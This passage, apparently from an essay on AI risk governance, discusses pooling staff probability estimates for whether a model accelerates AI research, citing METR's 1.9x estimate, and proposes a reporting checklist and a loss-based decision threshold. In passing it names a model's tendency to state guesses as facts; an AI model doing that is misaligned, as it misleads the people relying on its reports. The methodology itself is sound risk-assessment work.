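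*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. If the uncertainty is log-normal, with a median of 1.9 and 3 near the top of a 95% range, there is about a 40% chance that the pace has at least doubled. METR's measure may not match Anthropic's requirement of a sustained acceleration due to AI, so this doesn't prove the decision was wrong. But if a doubling is meant as an early warning, a 40% chance seems high enough to act on.

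Capability and risk assessments rely heavily on staff judgement to describe daily use, interpret tests and brief outside reviewers. Staff are well placed to notice weaknesses that no benchmark measures, such as a model's tendency to state guesses as facts. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, a developer could ask staff for dated probabilities before each round of formal tests, then publish how much each result changed the estimate.

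### A reporting checklist

An outsider should be able to repeat the calculation and change its assumptions. For the eight employees, a developer would need to publish the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Individual answers | 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, with repeat answers and the test results each person had seen |
| Assumed correlation | 0.5, for a 95% interval of about 1% to 64%, with results for 0.2 and 0.8 as well |
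| Bias range | 4.5% to 26%, for corrections of up to 1 in log-odds either way |
| Result under simpler rules | Median of 10% and plain average of 16.5%, beside the pooled 11.4% |
| Update on other evidence | 3% after one failed test that none of the panel had seen |
| Probability at which the decision changes | 20% |

Before it sees the answers, the developer should choose the probability above which it will add safeguards. Labels such as "low" and "very low" are a poor substitute because, as Mowshowitz points out, they have no strict definitions. The developer can choose this threshold by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. If leaving out necessary safeguards would be four times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and the developer should add safeguards whether the estimate is 11.4%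 or 3%.
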